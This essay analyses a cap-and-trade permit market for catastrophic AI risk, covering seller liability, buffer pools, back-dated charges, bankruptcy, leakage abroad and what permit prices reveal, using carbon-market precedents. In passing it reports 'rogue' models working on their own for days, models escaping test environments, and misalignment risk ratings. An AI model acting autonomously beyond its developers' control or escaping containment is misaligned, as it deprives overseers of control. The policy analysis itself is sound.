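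In the two-country model, buyer liability restricts trade more than seller liability does, and the seller usually prefers to be liable. But this depends on how the two rules are compared. In the main example, buyers expect 25% of permits to fail under buyer liability, and sellers make 25% more cuts than they sell under seller liability. A buyer therefore has to buy 1.33 permits to end up with one that holds, whereas a seller makes only 1.25 units of cuts for each permit. If sellers made 33% more cuts than they sold, the two rules would produce the same cuts and costs in the model's equations.

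A better argument for seller liability in an AI market is that A can test its own model, while B and C would have to rely on the official assessment that turned out to be wrong.

Seller liability works only if penalties are high enough. Rehdanz and Tol cite an analysis by Haites and Missfeldt suggesting that penalties for overselling must be at least 2.3 times the expected permit price, or $69m for a permit that costs $30m. They also describe ways to secure payment in advance. An escrow account would hold the seller's revenue until it had shown that it complied. But A's sale brought in $3bn, which would buy only 35 permits at the new price of $86.7m. Compulsory insurance could cover more, with higher premiums for less reliable sellers. However, a flaw in a shared evaluation method would affect every insured developer at once, so the insurer would need enough money to pay all the claims together.

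### What forest buffer pools can and can't cover

Forest carbon programmes deal with a similar problem. A landowner sells credits for carbon stored in trees, and years later the trees may burn. In California's programme, each forest project puts some of its credits into a shared *buffer pool*, with riskier projects contributing more. After a fire, the programme cancels credits from the pool to cover the lost carbon.

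Grayson Badgley and colleagues found in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022) that wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of this pool in less than a decade. Those losses equaled at least 95% of the credits that projects had contributed to cover a hundred years of fires. A single disease, sudden oak death, could use up all the credits set aside for diseases and insects. A pool for AI would have the same weakness, because its size would depend on the same risk estimates whose errors it was supposed to cover.

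If developers put 100 permits a year into such a pool, the cost of the cuts would rise from $9bn to about $12bn, and one year's contributions would cover only a tenth of A's shortfall. After ten years without a claim, the pool would hold 1,000 permits and could cover the whole shortfall, but the public would still face almost twice the ceiling while A's model stayed in service. A forest pool can replace a lost tonne with a tonne still stored in other trees, but cancelling an unused 2027 risk permit in 2030 doesn't make A's model any safer, because the permit only reflects the lower risk people faced in 2027.

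### Smaller caps and safety margins

Lowering next year's cap has the same timing problem and also penalizes developers that did nothing wrong. If A kept its model in service all year, the total would exceed the ceiling by 1,000 units, and subtracting that from the next cap would leave no permits. If A withdrew the model in July, the excess would be 250 units and the next cap would be 750. Taking the 250 permits from A alone would be fairer.

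Of these remedies, only a safety margin charged in advance reduces risk before anyone discovers the error. If the regulator required two permits for every assessed unit, developers could take only 500 assessed units between them. A doubling of every estimate would then bring the total exactly to the ceiling of 1,000, though a tripling would still exceed it. This protection would cost developers the same $30bn a year as after the doubling, even if the original estimates were right.

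The regulator could refund part of the margin once independent tests reduce the uncertainty, which would give developers a financial reason to welcome the tests.

A margin shouldn't replace an unbiased estimate. If an assessed risk of 500 units is the true average of the possible values, later revisions should balance out. For example, if there is a 10% chance that new tests will raise the figure to 1,500, it should fall to about 389 on average in the other 90% of cases. A regulator could check this across many models. If revisions add up to a large increase year after year, the method is biased and every new estimate should start higher.

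### Why developers might stop looking

A true-up can make it expensive for a developer to discover that its model is riskier than estimated. In the invented case, A's model caused 500 more units of risk between January and June than its permits covered. At $30m per unit, a back-dated charge would be $15bn. If a $10m test had a one-in-ten chance of revealing the problem, running it would cost an expected $1.5bn or so, before counting the lost revenue from a withdrawn model. A developer that expected nobody else to find the problem would save money by not testing.

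The charge also grows by about $82m for every day the model stays in service. This gives a developer a reason to find the higher risk early if it expects the risk to be discovered eventually, but it discourages a developer that has already waited too long from disclosing it.

The regulator could give a discount for disclosure. Suppose it halves A's back-dated charge to $7.5bn if A reports the problem itself, and doubles it to $30bn if someone else finds the problem first. A then saves money by reporting if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 25%. The real threshold would be higher, because reporting would also lose A income from the model. With no discount and no extra penalty, reporting would never be cheaper than waiting.

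Anthropic's August report shows how much judgement a revision can involve. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The company said that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it chose the higher rating because of uncertainty after recent incidents, The Next Web reports. A review by one of the company's models, included in the report, said the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company". If the higher rating had cost Anthropic billions of dollars in permits, it might have kept the lower one.

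Requiring permits only for problems that appear in a developer's records would also reward developers for keeping fewer records. The setting that turned off Anthropic's filters also turned off the logging, so the affected traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A regulator should treat missing records as a reason to assess a higher risk.

Independent testers have less reason to avoid bad news. In May 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning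 threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still depended on the company they were reviewing. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. Testers whose findings could cost a developer billions would need access to its models and the right to publish without its permission.

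The developer also shouldn't interpret the rule that decides what it owes. In February 2026, safety experts said that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not been shown to do so. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) says the models in the later Hugging Face incident reportedly worked on their own for days. That doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex could do the same, but the dispute shows that a developer's obligations can depend on how one condition is read.

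### Back-dated charges and the value of a permit

Back-dated charges make permits less useful as property. If assessors doubled every estimate, B could still sell its 350 permits for nearly what it paid, but they would no longer cover the model it bought them for. Investors and customers would be less willing to rely on a permit if a new test could leave its holder short at any time and also create a debt for previous years.

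Developers could fairly object to paying for past risk that no test could have detected, but their case would be weaker if they had overlooked a fault in their own safeguards. The regulator could therefore apply every new estimate from the day it was published, and back-date the charge only when the developer knew about the problem or should have found it. Under this rule, Anthropic's missing filters might justify a back-dated charge, while the new misuse tests for Opus 4.5 would affect only future permits. If the rule covered only known problems, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

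### Developers that can't pay

A large true-up could bankrupt a developer. Stranlund and Zhang (2007), in *Bankruptcy Risk and the Performance of Tradable Permit Markets*, model how this prospect changes a firm's behaviour. A firm expects a profit of π before paying for permits, but the actual profit is π(1 + *z*), where *z* is a random shock that averages zero. The firm owes a debt of *D*, has equity of *K* and must buy *n* permits at price *p*. It goes bankrupt if *z* is below

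(*pn* + *D* − *K*)/π − 1.

Suppose A expects a profit of $40bn, owes $10bn and has $30bn in equity. If it needs no more permits, it fails only when it loses more than $20bn. After the revision to 1,500 units, at a permit price of $86.7m, A would owe about $71bn more, made up of $38bn for permits and $33bn for safety work. If we count the safety work as debt, A would need a profit at least 27% higher than expected to survive.

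The danger of bankruptcy also makes a firm take more risk. Its owners can't lose more than their equity, so they ignore any losses beyond that. Stranlund and Zhang show that such a firm expands until its expected marginal profit, counting only the cases where it survives, equals the permit price. Suppose profits are equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below expectations, and the firm survives only in the good case. At a permit price of $30m, it would keep adding units of risk until the expected profit from the next one fell to $20m, because that unit would earn $30m in the good case. A financially secure firm would stop when the expected profit fell to $30m.

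A true-up could therefore make a developer more willing to take risks just after its model turned out to be dangerous. Stranlund and Zhang find that giving financially weak firms more free permits reduces the distortion, but giving them to this developer would reward it for underestimating its risk.

Their model also assumes that every firm holds all the permits it needs. With a true-up, a developer pays for the added risk only after creating it, and could go bankrupt before paying. The regulator could require a deposit before release and make sure it can shut down a bankrupt developer's model before creditors sell the weights.

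Even a developer that pays in full can't undo the risk that people faced before the revision. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model either. Suppose an open-weight model that seemed to carry 300 units of risk a year turns out to carry 900. All other developers would then have to share the remaining 100 units for as long as the danger lasted. The regulator therefore has to account for possible upward revisions before it approves the release.

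## Development that moves outside the cap

A developer facing a permit bill of several billion dollars could move its riskiest work to a country that doesn't require permits. An AI catastrophe there could still harm people inside the capped area, and their regulator could no longer inspect the system.

### How much of the cut survives

The *leakage rate* is the rise in risk that a cap causes outside the capped area, divided by the cut inside it. In the invented market, developers cut their risk from 1,600 units to 1,000. Suppose 400 of those 600 units come from better safeguards and the other 200 from moving projects abroad. If weaker oversight makes those projects twice as risky there, they add 400 units outside the cap. The leakage rate is then 400/600, or 67%, and the world's risk falls by only 200 units.

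The regulator could still truthfully report that risk inside the cap had fallen to 1,000. The market would also look healthier, because with only 400 units left to cut, the permit price would fall from $30m to $20m and the cost of the cuts from $9bn to $4bn.

The table shows the leakage rate for other cases, each with an apparent cut of 600 units.

| Units that move abroad | Half as risky there | Equally risky | Twice as risky | Four times as risky |
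|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 200 | 17% | 33% | 67% | 133% |
| 400 | 33% | 67% | 133% | 267% |

The cap increases total catastrophe risk if leakage exceeds 100%, meaning that projects that move outside the cap add more risk there than the cap appears to remove inside it. If projects become twice as risky when they move, this happens once moves account for more than half of the apparent reduction.

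### Electricity that crosses state lines

California imported about a third of its electricity in 2016, so a cap on its own power plants would have been easy to avoid. The state therefore makes importers surrender permits for the emissions from the power they bring in. Sellers can get around this by "resource shuffling", as Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022) explain in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*. A seller assigns a clean plant's output to California on paper and sells a coal plant's output to customers elsewhere. California's reported emissions fall, although the same plants may be running as before. The emissions that importers had to cover fell from 36.2 million tonnes in 2013 to 21.0 million in 2016, and resource shuffling may explain some of that fall.

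Lo Prete and colleagues simulated the western grid and estimated leakage of 96% for 2013 and 83% for 2016. They also compared western power plants with similar plants elsewhere in the country, which gave ranges of 41% to 218% and 17% to 177% for the same years. Both ranges include 100%, so total emissions could have fallen or risen. The second method is also biased towards finding leakage, because it counts only the seasons and times of day in which output shifted in the direction leakage would predict. These estimates are better evidence that some leakage occurred than they are of any particular rate.

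Leakage did less harm in RGGI, the northeastern states' market. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, found that the cap reduced coal power in the member states and increased gas power in neighbouring areas. Lo Prete and colleagues say that study implies a leakage rate of about 50% and lower total emissions. Fell and Maniloff's earlier working paper, *Beneficial Leakage* (2015), estimated that a quarter of the apparent cuts had leaked, but that the shift lowered total emissions by an extra 1% because the plants outside were cleaner.

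New York's grid operator looked for signs that RGGI had increased power imports from Pennsylvania. According to Power Magazine, one of the operator's managers said the effect was hard to detect, partly because permits were cheap compared with electricity. Permits for AI risk would not be cheap, so developers would have more reason to move outside the cap.

### The EU's charge at the border

The EU charges for carbon at its border so that foreign producers selling there face the same carbon cost as European ones, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*. The charge covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Since 1 January 2026, importers have owed certificates for the emissions from making these goods. The certificate price follows prices in the EU's permit auctions and was €75.36 a tonne for the first quarter, according to EUROMETAL's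 *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*.

The charge is too new for its effects to be known. Importers have until 30 September 2027 to surrender their first certificates, and those that surrender too few will pay €100 for each missing tonne, according to Mondaq's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price*. Meanwhile, the EU is reducing the free permits it gives its own producers of these goods by 2.5% a year in 2026 and 2027, ICAP reports.

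Under the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM), importers can deduct a carbon price that a producer has paid abroad. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the November rules explicitly recognise Turkey's carbon market. Iceland and Norway will apply the charge to their own imports from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026).

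A border charge on steel doesn't cover imported machines made of steel. On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) to 417 downstream products from 2028, with an emergency brake for price spikes (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). The EU still has to adopt the deal. Officials also have to catch importers who put goods in the wrong category or declare too few of them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) discusses both risks.

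### What an AI developer can move

Training is the easiest part of development to move. A developer can rent a data centre abroad while its staff stay at home, then copy the finished weights anywhere. It can also release a model first, or only, in countries without a cap. Moving staff is harder and building new data centres takes longer, but both are possible. Customers mostly stay where they are. Advanced chips can cross borders, but only a few companies make them, so a government with power over those companies can influence where the chips go.

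Chinese laboratories have shown that computing work can move across borders. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries, and in August a US agency was mapping this practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. It has also reportedly looked for computing capacity in Europe, mainly to run models (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

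Moonshot expects that losing all access to overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

But these companies went abroad for chips they couldn't buy at home, not to escape safety rules. No study appears to have examined whether safety regulation has led a frontier developer to move. Existing laws would be a poor test anyway, because they mostly require reports and safety plans, which cost far less than $30m per unit of risk.

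### Permits for access to customers

One remedy is to require permits from any developer that serves customers inside the capped area, wherever it trained its model. This would work like the EU's border charge, but it has two complications.

Each tonne of steel has its own emissions, so an importer pays only for what it brings in, but a model's risk can't be divided up by customer. Suppose a foreign model carries 300 units of risk worldwide and 40% of its customers are inside the cap. If the regulator requires permits for 40% of the risk, the developer pays $3.6bn and nothing for the other 180 units. If it requires permits for all 300 units, the developer pays $9bn. A developer that earns $12bn a year inside the cap will pay that, but one that earns $6bn will leave. People inside the cap will then lose access to the model but still be exposed to its risk.

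Second, the EU sells importers as many certificates as they need, so its border charge puts a price on foreign emissions without capping them. An AI regulator could do the same, but foreign risk could then grow without limit. If foreign developers instead had to buy from the same 1,000 permits as everyone else, domestic developers would have fewer and the price would rise.

California's experience with power plants suggests that a company could respond by selling its safest model inside the cap and running a more dangerous one elsewhere, a practice known in electricity markets as resource shuffling. The regulator could prevent this by making market access depend on the risk of all the company's systems worldwide, including those it uses only internally.

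An AI regulator would also need a rule for foreign developers that refuse inspection. California lets electricity importers use a standard emission figure for some power, and Lo Prete and colleagues suggest that limiting this option may reduce leakage. If an AI regulator assigned 400 units to any system it couldn't inspect, a developer whose system carried 200 units would accept inspection, while one with a 900-unit system would refuse and save 500 permits, worth $15bn. The standard figure would therefore have to be close to the worst plausible case.

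None of this affects a developer with no customers inside the cap. Free permits wouldn't either, though they might stop a domestic developer from leaving, which is their purpose in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. A free supply is worth $9bn a year to a developer that needs 300 permits, but it is a reason to stay only if the developer loses the permits when it leaves and can't sell them first.

### Duties on chip and cloud suppliers

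A regulator could also act through the companies that supply computing power. The closest precedent is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese laboratory can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

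The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need roughly four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later used for a restricted customer. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

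Suppliers have to investigate who owns their customers. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

A permit regulator could similarly forbid cloud companies from renting more than a set amount of computing power to any developer without permits. Unlike a market-access rule, this would reach developers that have no customers inside the cap. But it would need the cooperation of the few countries that control the chip supply, and a country that made its own advanced chips could ignore it. The limit would also share the weaknesses of compute permits, since it would ignore how dangerous each system is and encourage developers to find ways to use fewer chips. In November the Chinese company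 Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models about three to four times its size.

### Linked caps and a shared cap

If two countries have caps but permits cost $30m a unit in one and $10m in the other, a developer saves $20m a unit by moving to the cheaper one. If each country accepts the other's permits, trading brings the two prices together and removes that reason to move. The Pace Energy and Climate Center's *Emissions Leakage In RGGI* recommends linking with more states and covering imported power as remedies for leakage.

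Linking also sends money abroad. Weitzman (2015), in *Internationally-Tradable Permits Can Be Riskier for a Country*, compares linked permits with a carbon price whose revenue each country keeps. Suppose the linked price stays at $30m, and safety work in one country unexpectedly costs $5m more per unit. Given the invented market's cost lines, that country's developers would cut 100 fewer units and buy 100 permits from abroad for $3bn. Under a tax of $30m a unit, they would pay the same $3bn to their own government. Weitzman argues that a cautious country would prefer the tax.

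The larger danger with risk permits is that a government could profit by being lenient. If it issued its developers 100 more permits than they needed, they could sell the extra permits abroad for $3bn, and the buyers could take another 100 units of risk. It could get the same result by letting its assessors accept safety measures that don't work. In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, the Commission could at least compare governments' plans with national emissions. Countries with linked risk markets would have to inspect each other's systems or agree on a single assessor.

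An international cap such as Plan A's would go further, since developers couldn't escape it by moving from one member country to another. The members would have to agree on how to divide the permits. If they shared out 1,000 units of risk by world population, the United States would get about 40 and China about 170. Dividing them by current risk would give the most to the countries with the most dangerous systems. Neither side has an obvious reason to accept the other's preferred rule, and any country that stayed out would become more attractive to developers looking to move.

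### When leakage is negative

A cap can also lower risk abroad, which makes leakage negative. If developers under the cap cut 600 units and foreign developers copy their safeguards and cut 150, the leakage rate is −25%. Published safety methods are easy to copy, and a developer that sells in both places may find it easier to run one safer version everywhere than to maintain two. In the opening example, however, projects that moved abroad added 400 units, so copying would have to remove more than 400 for leakage to be negative overall.

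Rules can also spread to other countries. The EU deducts carbon prices paid abroad from its charge on imports, so a foreign government that sets its own carbon price can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. A market-access rule for AI with a similar deduction would give other governments the same reason to charge for risk.

Foreign developers may also depend on the models that a cap would delay. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. One of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards against this kind of copying are partly responsible for the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model. If developers outside the cap learn from the leaders' models, delaying those models would slow them down too, but only until they caught up. They would then have less to copy and could win customers that the capped developers were too slow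 to serve.

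## What permit prices reveal about developers' beliefs

AI developers know more about their own systems than any regulator does, but the price of a risk permit mainly shows how much money they can make or save by taking a little more risk, rather than how dangerous they think those systems are.

### What a bank regulator could learn

In *Monetary Policy as Financial Stability Regulation* (2012), the economist Jeremy Stein proposed that regulators learn from a permit price. Banks like short-term debt because it is cheap, but in a crisis they may have to repay it by selling assets at very low prices, and the buyers then have less money for new investment. Individual banks don't always take this harm fully into account, so together they may borrow too much. A regulator could cap their short-term debt, but the right cap depends on how good the banks' investment opportunities are, which only the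 banks know.

Stein would therefore give banks tradable permits for short-term debt. A bank will pay up to the extra profit that one more unit of debt would bring, so the permit price equals that profit. In an example from Stein's 2011 working paper, the regulator limits debt to 55.2 units, and permits trade at 0.0056 per unit. Investment then becomes more productive, and the price jumps to 0.0146. The regulator works out the new productivity from the price and raises the limit to 58.9 units, which lowers the price to 0.0054.

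This works only because the regulator already knows everything else in the model, including the 2% chance of a crisis. If productivity stays the same but banks come to believe that the chance is only 0.9%, the price in Stein's equations jumps to about the same 0.0146. The regulator would conclude that investments had improved and allow more debt, when the banks might only have become complacent.

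### Two developers, one bid

Developers in the invented market cut their assessed risk until the next cut would cost as much as a permit. A permit price of $30m therefore means that the next cut would cost $30m, including any profit lost by delaying or weakening a model. A developer's own estimate of the risk doesn't affect this calculation, because the number of permits it owes depends on the assessors' estimate.

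Its own estimate does matter if it expects a catastrophe to cost it money. Let *m* be the cost of cutting the next assessed unit, *L* the developer's own loss in a catastrophe, and *b* the number of true units that it believes each assessed unit represents. Taking one more assessed unit of risk saves *m* but adds an expected loss of *bL*/1,000,000. The most the developer will pay for a permit is therefore

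*p* = *m* − *bL*/1,000,000.

The regulator sees *p* but not the three quantities that determine it. The table compares two developers whose beliefs differ by a factor of 100.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed risk (units) | 500 | 500 |
| Risk the developer believes in (units) | 50 | 5,000 |
| Cost of cutting the next unit | $30m | $30m |
| Highest bid if it ignores its own losses | $30m | $30m |
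| Highest bid if a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion | $29.9m | $20m |

If the developers ignore their own losses, as companies close to bankruptcy might, they bid the same amount. If they count their losses, their bids differ, but the regulator still can't infer their beliefs from the bids. A pessimist whose next cut in risk cost $39.9m would bid $29.9m, the same as the optimist.

Permit prices also fall when developers are more afraid of a catastrophe. If all three developers in the invented market shared the pessimist's view and expected to lose $1 trillion each, permits would cost $20m instead of $30m. Cheaper safeguards could have the same effect. If the developers believed the true risk was 30 times the assessed risk, they would make all 600 cuts voluntarily and the price would be zero. A price of zero could therefore mean that developers are frightened, or that the cap is too loose,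 as it was when the EU's permits became worthless.

### Bets on future rules

If developers can save permits for later years, the price also reflects what they expect the regulator to do. In the invented market, halving the ceiling to 500 units would raise the price to $55m. Traders who saw a 40% chance of this next year would expect an average price of $40m. At 5% interest, they would pay up to about $38m now for a permit to save, though their saving would bring next year's price down somewhat. But they might expect a lower ceiling because AI looks more dangerous, or just because an election is coming.

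An expected true-up can affect the price in the same way. When developer A's assessed risk rose by 1,000 units in the earlier example, the permit price rose to $86.7m. If A had suspected the increase was coming, it could have bought permits beforehand and pushed up the price. But A would do this only if it expected the assessors to find the problem, since a danger they miss doesn't change how many permits A owes.

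The price would be even less useful as a warning of a flaw in the assessors' method. When every estimate doubled in the earlier example, the price settled at $27.5m once developers had added safeguards. A trader who foresaw the doubling would have no reason to pay more for permits, unless they expected the price to spike before it settled.

### A belief stated in words

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", Fortune (2026) reported. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, or roughly 10,500 risk units. That is more than ten times the invented market's ceiling for all developers combined. Others give odds of 20% or far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

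*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, so spreading the 10% evenly over ten years probably misrepresents his view. If the risk were 0.1% a year for the first five years, it would have to average about 2% a year for the next five to reach 10% in total.

By contrast, a post on the blog Interconnects puts the probability of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing". If Hubinger and the blogger each ran a developer with the same costs, and neither counted the company's own losses, they would pay the same price for a permit. Only their public statements would show that they disagreed, and nobody loses money by stating a wrong probability.

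### Paying companies to report their costs

In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel designed a scheme that gives companies a financial reason to tell a regulator the truth. As Montero (2006) explains in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, each company reports how much it would pay for different amounts of pollution. The regulator adds up the reports and finds the quantity at which one more unit is worth as much to the companies as the harm it does. It issues that many permits and promises to buy back unused ones at a price equal to that harm.

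Suppose the harm from each extra unit in the invented market rises steadily, from nothing to $30m for the thousandth. If developers report their true costs, the regulator issues 1,000 permits and the price is $30m. If they claim that cuts cost twice as much as they do, it issues 1,231 permits and offers to buy them back at $36.9m, so nobody sells for less. If they claim that cuts cost half as much, it issues only 727, and the shortage pushes the price to $43.6m. Developers that have to buy their permits therefore do best by telling the truth.

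Montero shows that the scheme fails if companies get their permits free, because they then exaggerate their costs as much as possible and sell the surplus permits back to the regulator. They also have a reason to exaggerate if they expect to buy permits cheaply in an uncompetitive auction, and an auction with only three developers is likely to be uncompetitive.

Even when the scheme works, it reveals only costs, and the regulator still has to know how much harm each unit does. In *Informationally Efficient Climate Policy*, Lemoine (2022) describes this as a common limitation of market-based pollution policies, which draw on what companies know about their own costs but leave the regulator to estimate the damage.

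Lemoine proposes "carbon shares" to draw on what traders know about damage as well. A company that emits carbon pays a deposit and gets a tradable share. The regulator gradually refunds the deposit to whoever holds the share, but refunds less when it measures more climate damage. If the deposit is $300 and the share sells for $200, emitting costs the company $100, which is roughly what traders expect the damage to be. This design suits a harm that regulators can measure every year, but an AI catastrophe might cause no damage until the year it happened.

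### Separating the permit from the bet

Adamson and Sagar (2002), in *Managing Climate Risks Using a Tradable Contingent Security Approach*, object that permits and carbon taxes don't account for how much people disagree about the likelihood of climate change. Their patent application, *Tradable contingent securities bundled with activity permits* (2001), combines each permit with a kind of bond. The bondholder gets the money back with interest if a specified harm doesn't occur by a set date; otherwise, the money goes to the people affected.

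After the first auction, owners can sell the permit and the bond separately. The permit's price then depends on demand for the activity, and the bond's price depends on how likely buyers think the harm is. An ordinary permit market doesn't give the regulator this second price. If a bond that would be worth $1,000 if there were no chance of harm sells for $900, buyers put the chance of harm at about 10%, ignoring any extra return they want for bearing risk.

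The method works less well for small probabilities. At a risk ceiling of 0.1% a year, a one-year bond would lose only $1 of its $1,000 value. If the true risk were ten times as high and buyers knew it, the bond would lose $10, but a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would have almost the same effect. To separate the two effects, the regulator would have to compare the bond with an otherwise equally safe one that had no such condition.

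Someone also has to decide whether the harm has happened. For disputed harms, such as a loss of biodiversity from genetically modified crops, Adamson and Sagar suggest a panel of judges. An AI regulator might need such a panel to decide whether an AI system had caused a cyberattack or people had only used the system to plan the attack.

### Permits tied to the weather

Hsu (2014), a law professor, would link permits to outcomes that anyone can measure. A carbon tax would rise or fall each year with an index of temperature, extreme weather, sea level, ocean acidity and strong hurricanes, averaged over several years. Companies could also buy permits, each exempting one tonne of emissions from the tax in a particular future year. The price of a 2035 permit would therefore be what traders expected the tax to be that year.

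Suppose the tax will be $20 a tonne if the climate stays much the same and $60 if it gets worse. Ignoring interest, a permit price of $32 implies a 30% chance of the worse outcome. The price doesn't show why traders put the chance at 30%. Hsu considers this acceptable, since a forecast of more hurricanes is useful even if nobody agrees on the cause.

Elmira Aliakbari and Ross McKitrick studied a version tied to temperature alone in *Information Aggregation in a Prediction Market for Climate Outcomes*. Traders would have to forecast warming to value an exemption.

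A similar tax on AI could rise with the number of serious incidents, such as models escaping from test environments. The price of future exemptions would then reflect how many incidents traders expected. But Hsu wants measures that nobody can manipulate, and leaves out forest fires and floods partly because public policy affects them. Unlike hurricanes, AI incidents can go unnoticed if companies don't look for them, and a tax on each incident would give companies a reason not to look, as a back-dated true-up would.

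### A camera and two insurers

The forum post *Secondary Risk Markets* addresses a different problem, that a customer can choose the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk. In its example, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance she will break it, while Carol thinks the chance is 9%. Bob will insure Alice for $51, which gives him an expected profit of $1. Carol thinks this is too cheap, but she has no way to profit if she is right.

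Under the post's proposal, Bob must put up $2,000. Half would pay for the camera if Alice broke it, and the other half would back $10 claims that Bob must offer for sale, one at each percentage point of risk from 0% to 100%. Each claim pays out if the camera breaks. Bob buys back the five cheapest. Carol buys the next four for $2.80, and they would pay her $40 in total if the camera broke. Bob expects to pay out $2 on them and Carol expects to receive $3.60, so each expects to gain 80 cents.

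Bob and Carol can keep trading until the price settles at about 7%. If Alice's premium follows that price, she pays $70, so she borrows the camera only if using it is worth more than that to her. Over many such bets, money moves from poor forecasters to good ones. If the true chance is 5%, for example, Carol loses money to Bob on average.

A commenter objected that Bob and Carol's side bet needn't change what Alice pays, and the post's author accepted that Bob could buy back all the claims himself. Another concern was that Carol would profit from breaking the camera. In a market for AI risk, someone could similarly profit from sabotaging a developer's safeguards.

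The author also considered selling permits to train three AI systems a year, but thought this would favour whoever "thinks they can make the most money from success".

### Who collects after an extinction?

*Secondary Risk Markets* acknowledges that nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. A contract that pays $1m after human extinction is worthless even to someone who is sure that extinction is coming. Adamson and Sagar's bond fails for a related reason. It would pay out in every future in which its owner was alive to spend the money, so it would be worth as much to its owner as an ordinary bond, whatever they believed about extinction.

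A pessimist could instead borrow money now. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to accept $100 today and repay up to $111, plus ordinary interest, if the world survives the decade. But this adds only about one percentage point a year to the interest rate, so a lender couldn't tell whether the borrower feared extinction or just needed cash.

The author prefers bets on questions that will be settled soon, such as how a lawsuit against an AI company will end. For a permit regulator, a more useful contract might pay $1 if AI caused at least 50 deaths or $1bn in damage in a given year. If it traded at 2 cents, buyers would be estimating the chance at about 2%. If the regulator's assessors had estimated 0.1%, the regulator would have good reason to check their method.

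But the regulator couldn't work out the chance of extinction from the chance of a disaster without knowing how often such disasters would kill everyone. A 2% chance of a disaster would mean 200 units of extinction risk if one in 100 killed everyone, but only two units if one in 10,000 did. Hubinger and the blogger at Interconnects could agree on the contract's price and still disagree completely about extinction, since the blogger also thinks that many AI risks are likely to cause harm.

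### When the price says little

These contracts produce a useful price only if enough people trade them, and Lemoine notes that many prediction markets have too few traders. Bundling a bond with every permit would help because each permit sold would put another bond on the market. Outsiders could trade the bonds even if only three developers needed the permits.

With so few developers, the permit price can also change for reasons unrelated to costs or beliefs about risk. If A held back permits to raise the price, or hoarded them to shut out a rival, the regulator could mistake the higher price for a rise in the cost of safeguards.

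Price limits also hide information. With 1,000 permits and a price ceiling of $40m, the price would be $40m whether the developers' unregulated risk was 1,800 units or 5,000. The regulator would learn more from the number of extra permits it sold, which would be zero in the first case and 3,200 in the second.
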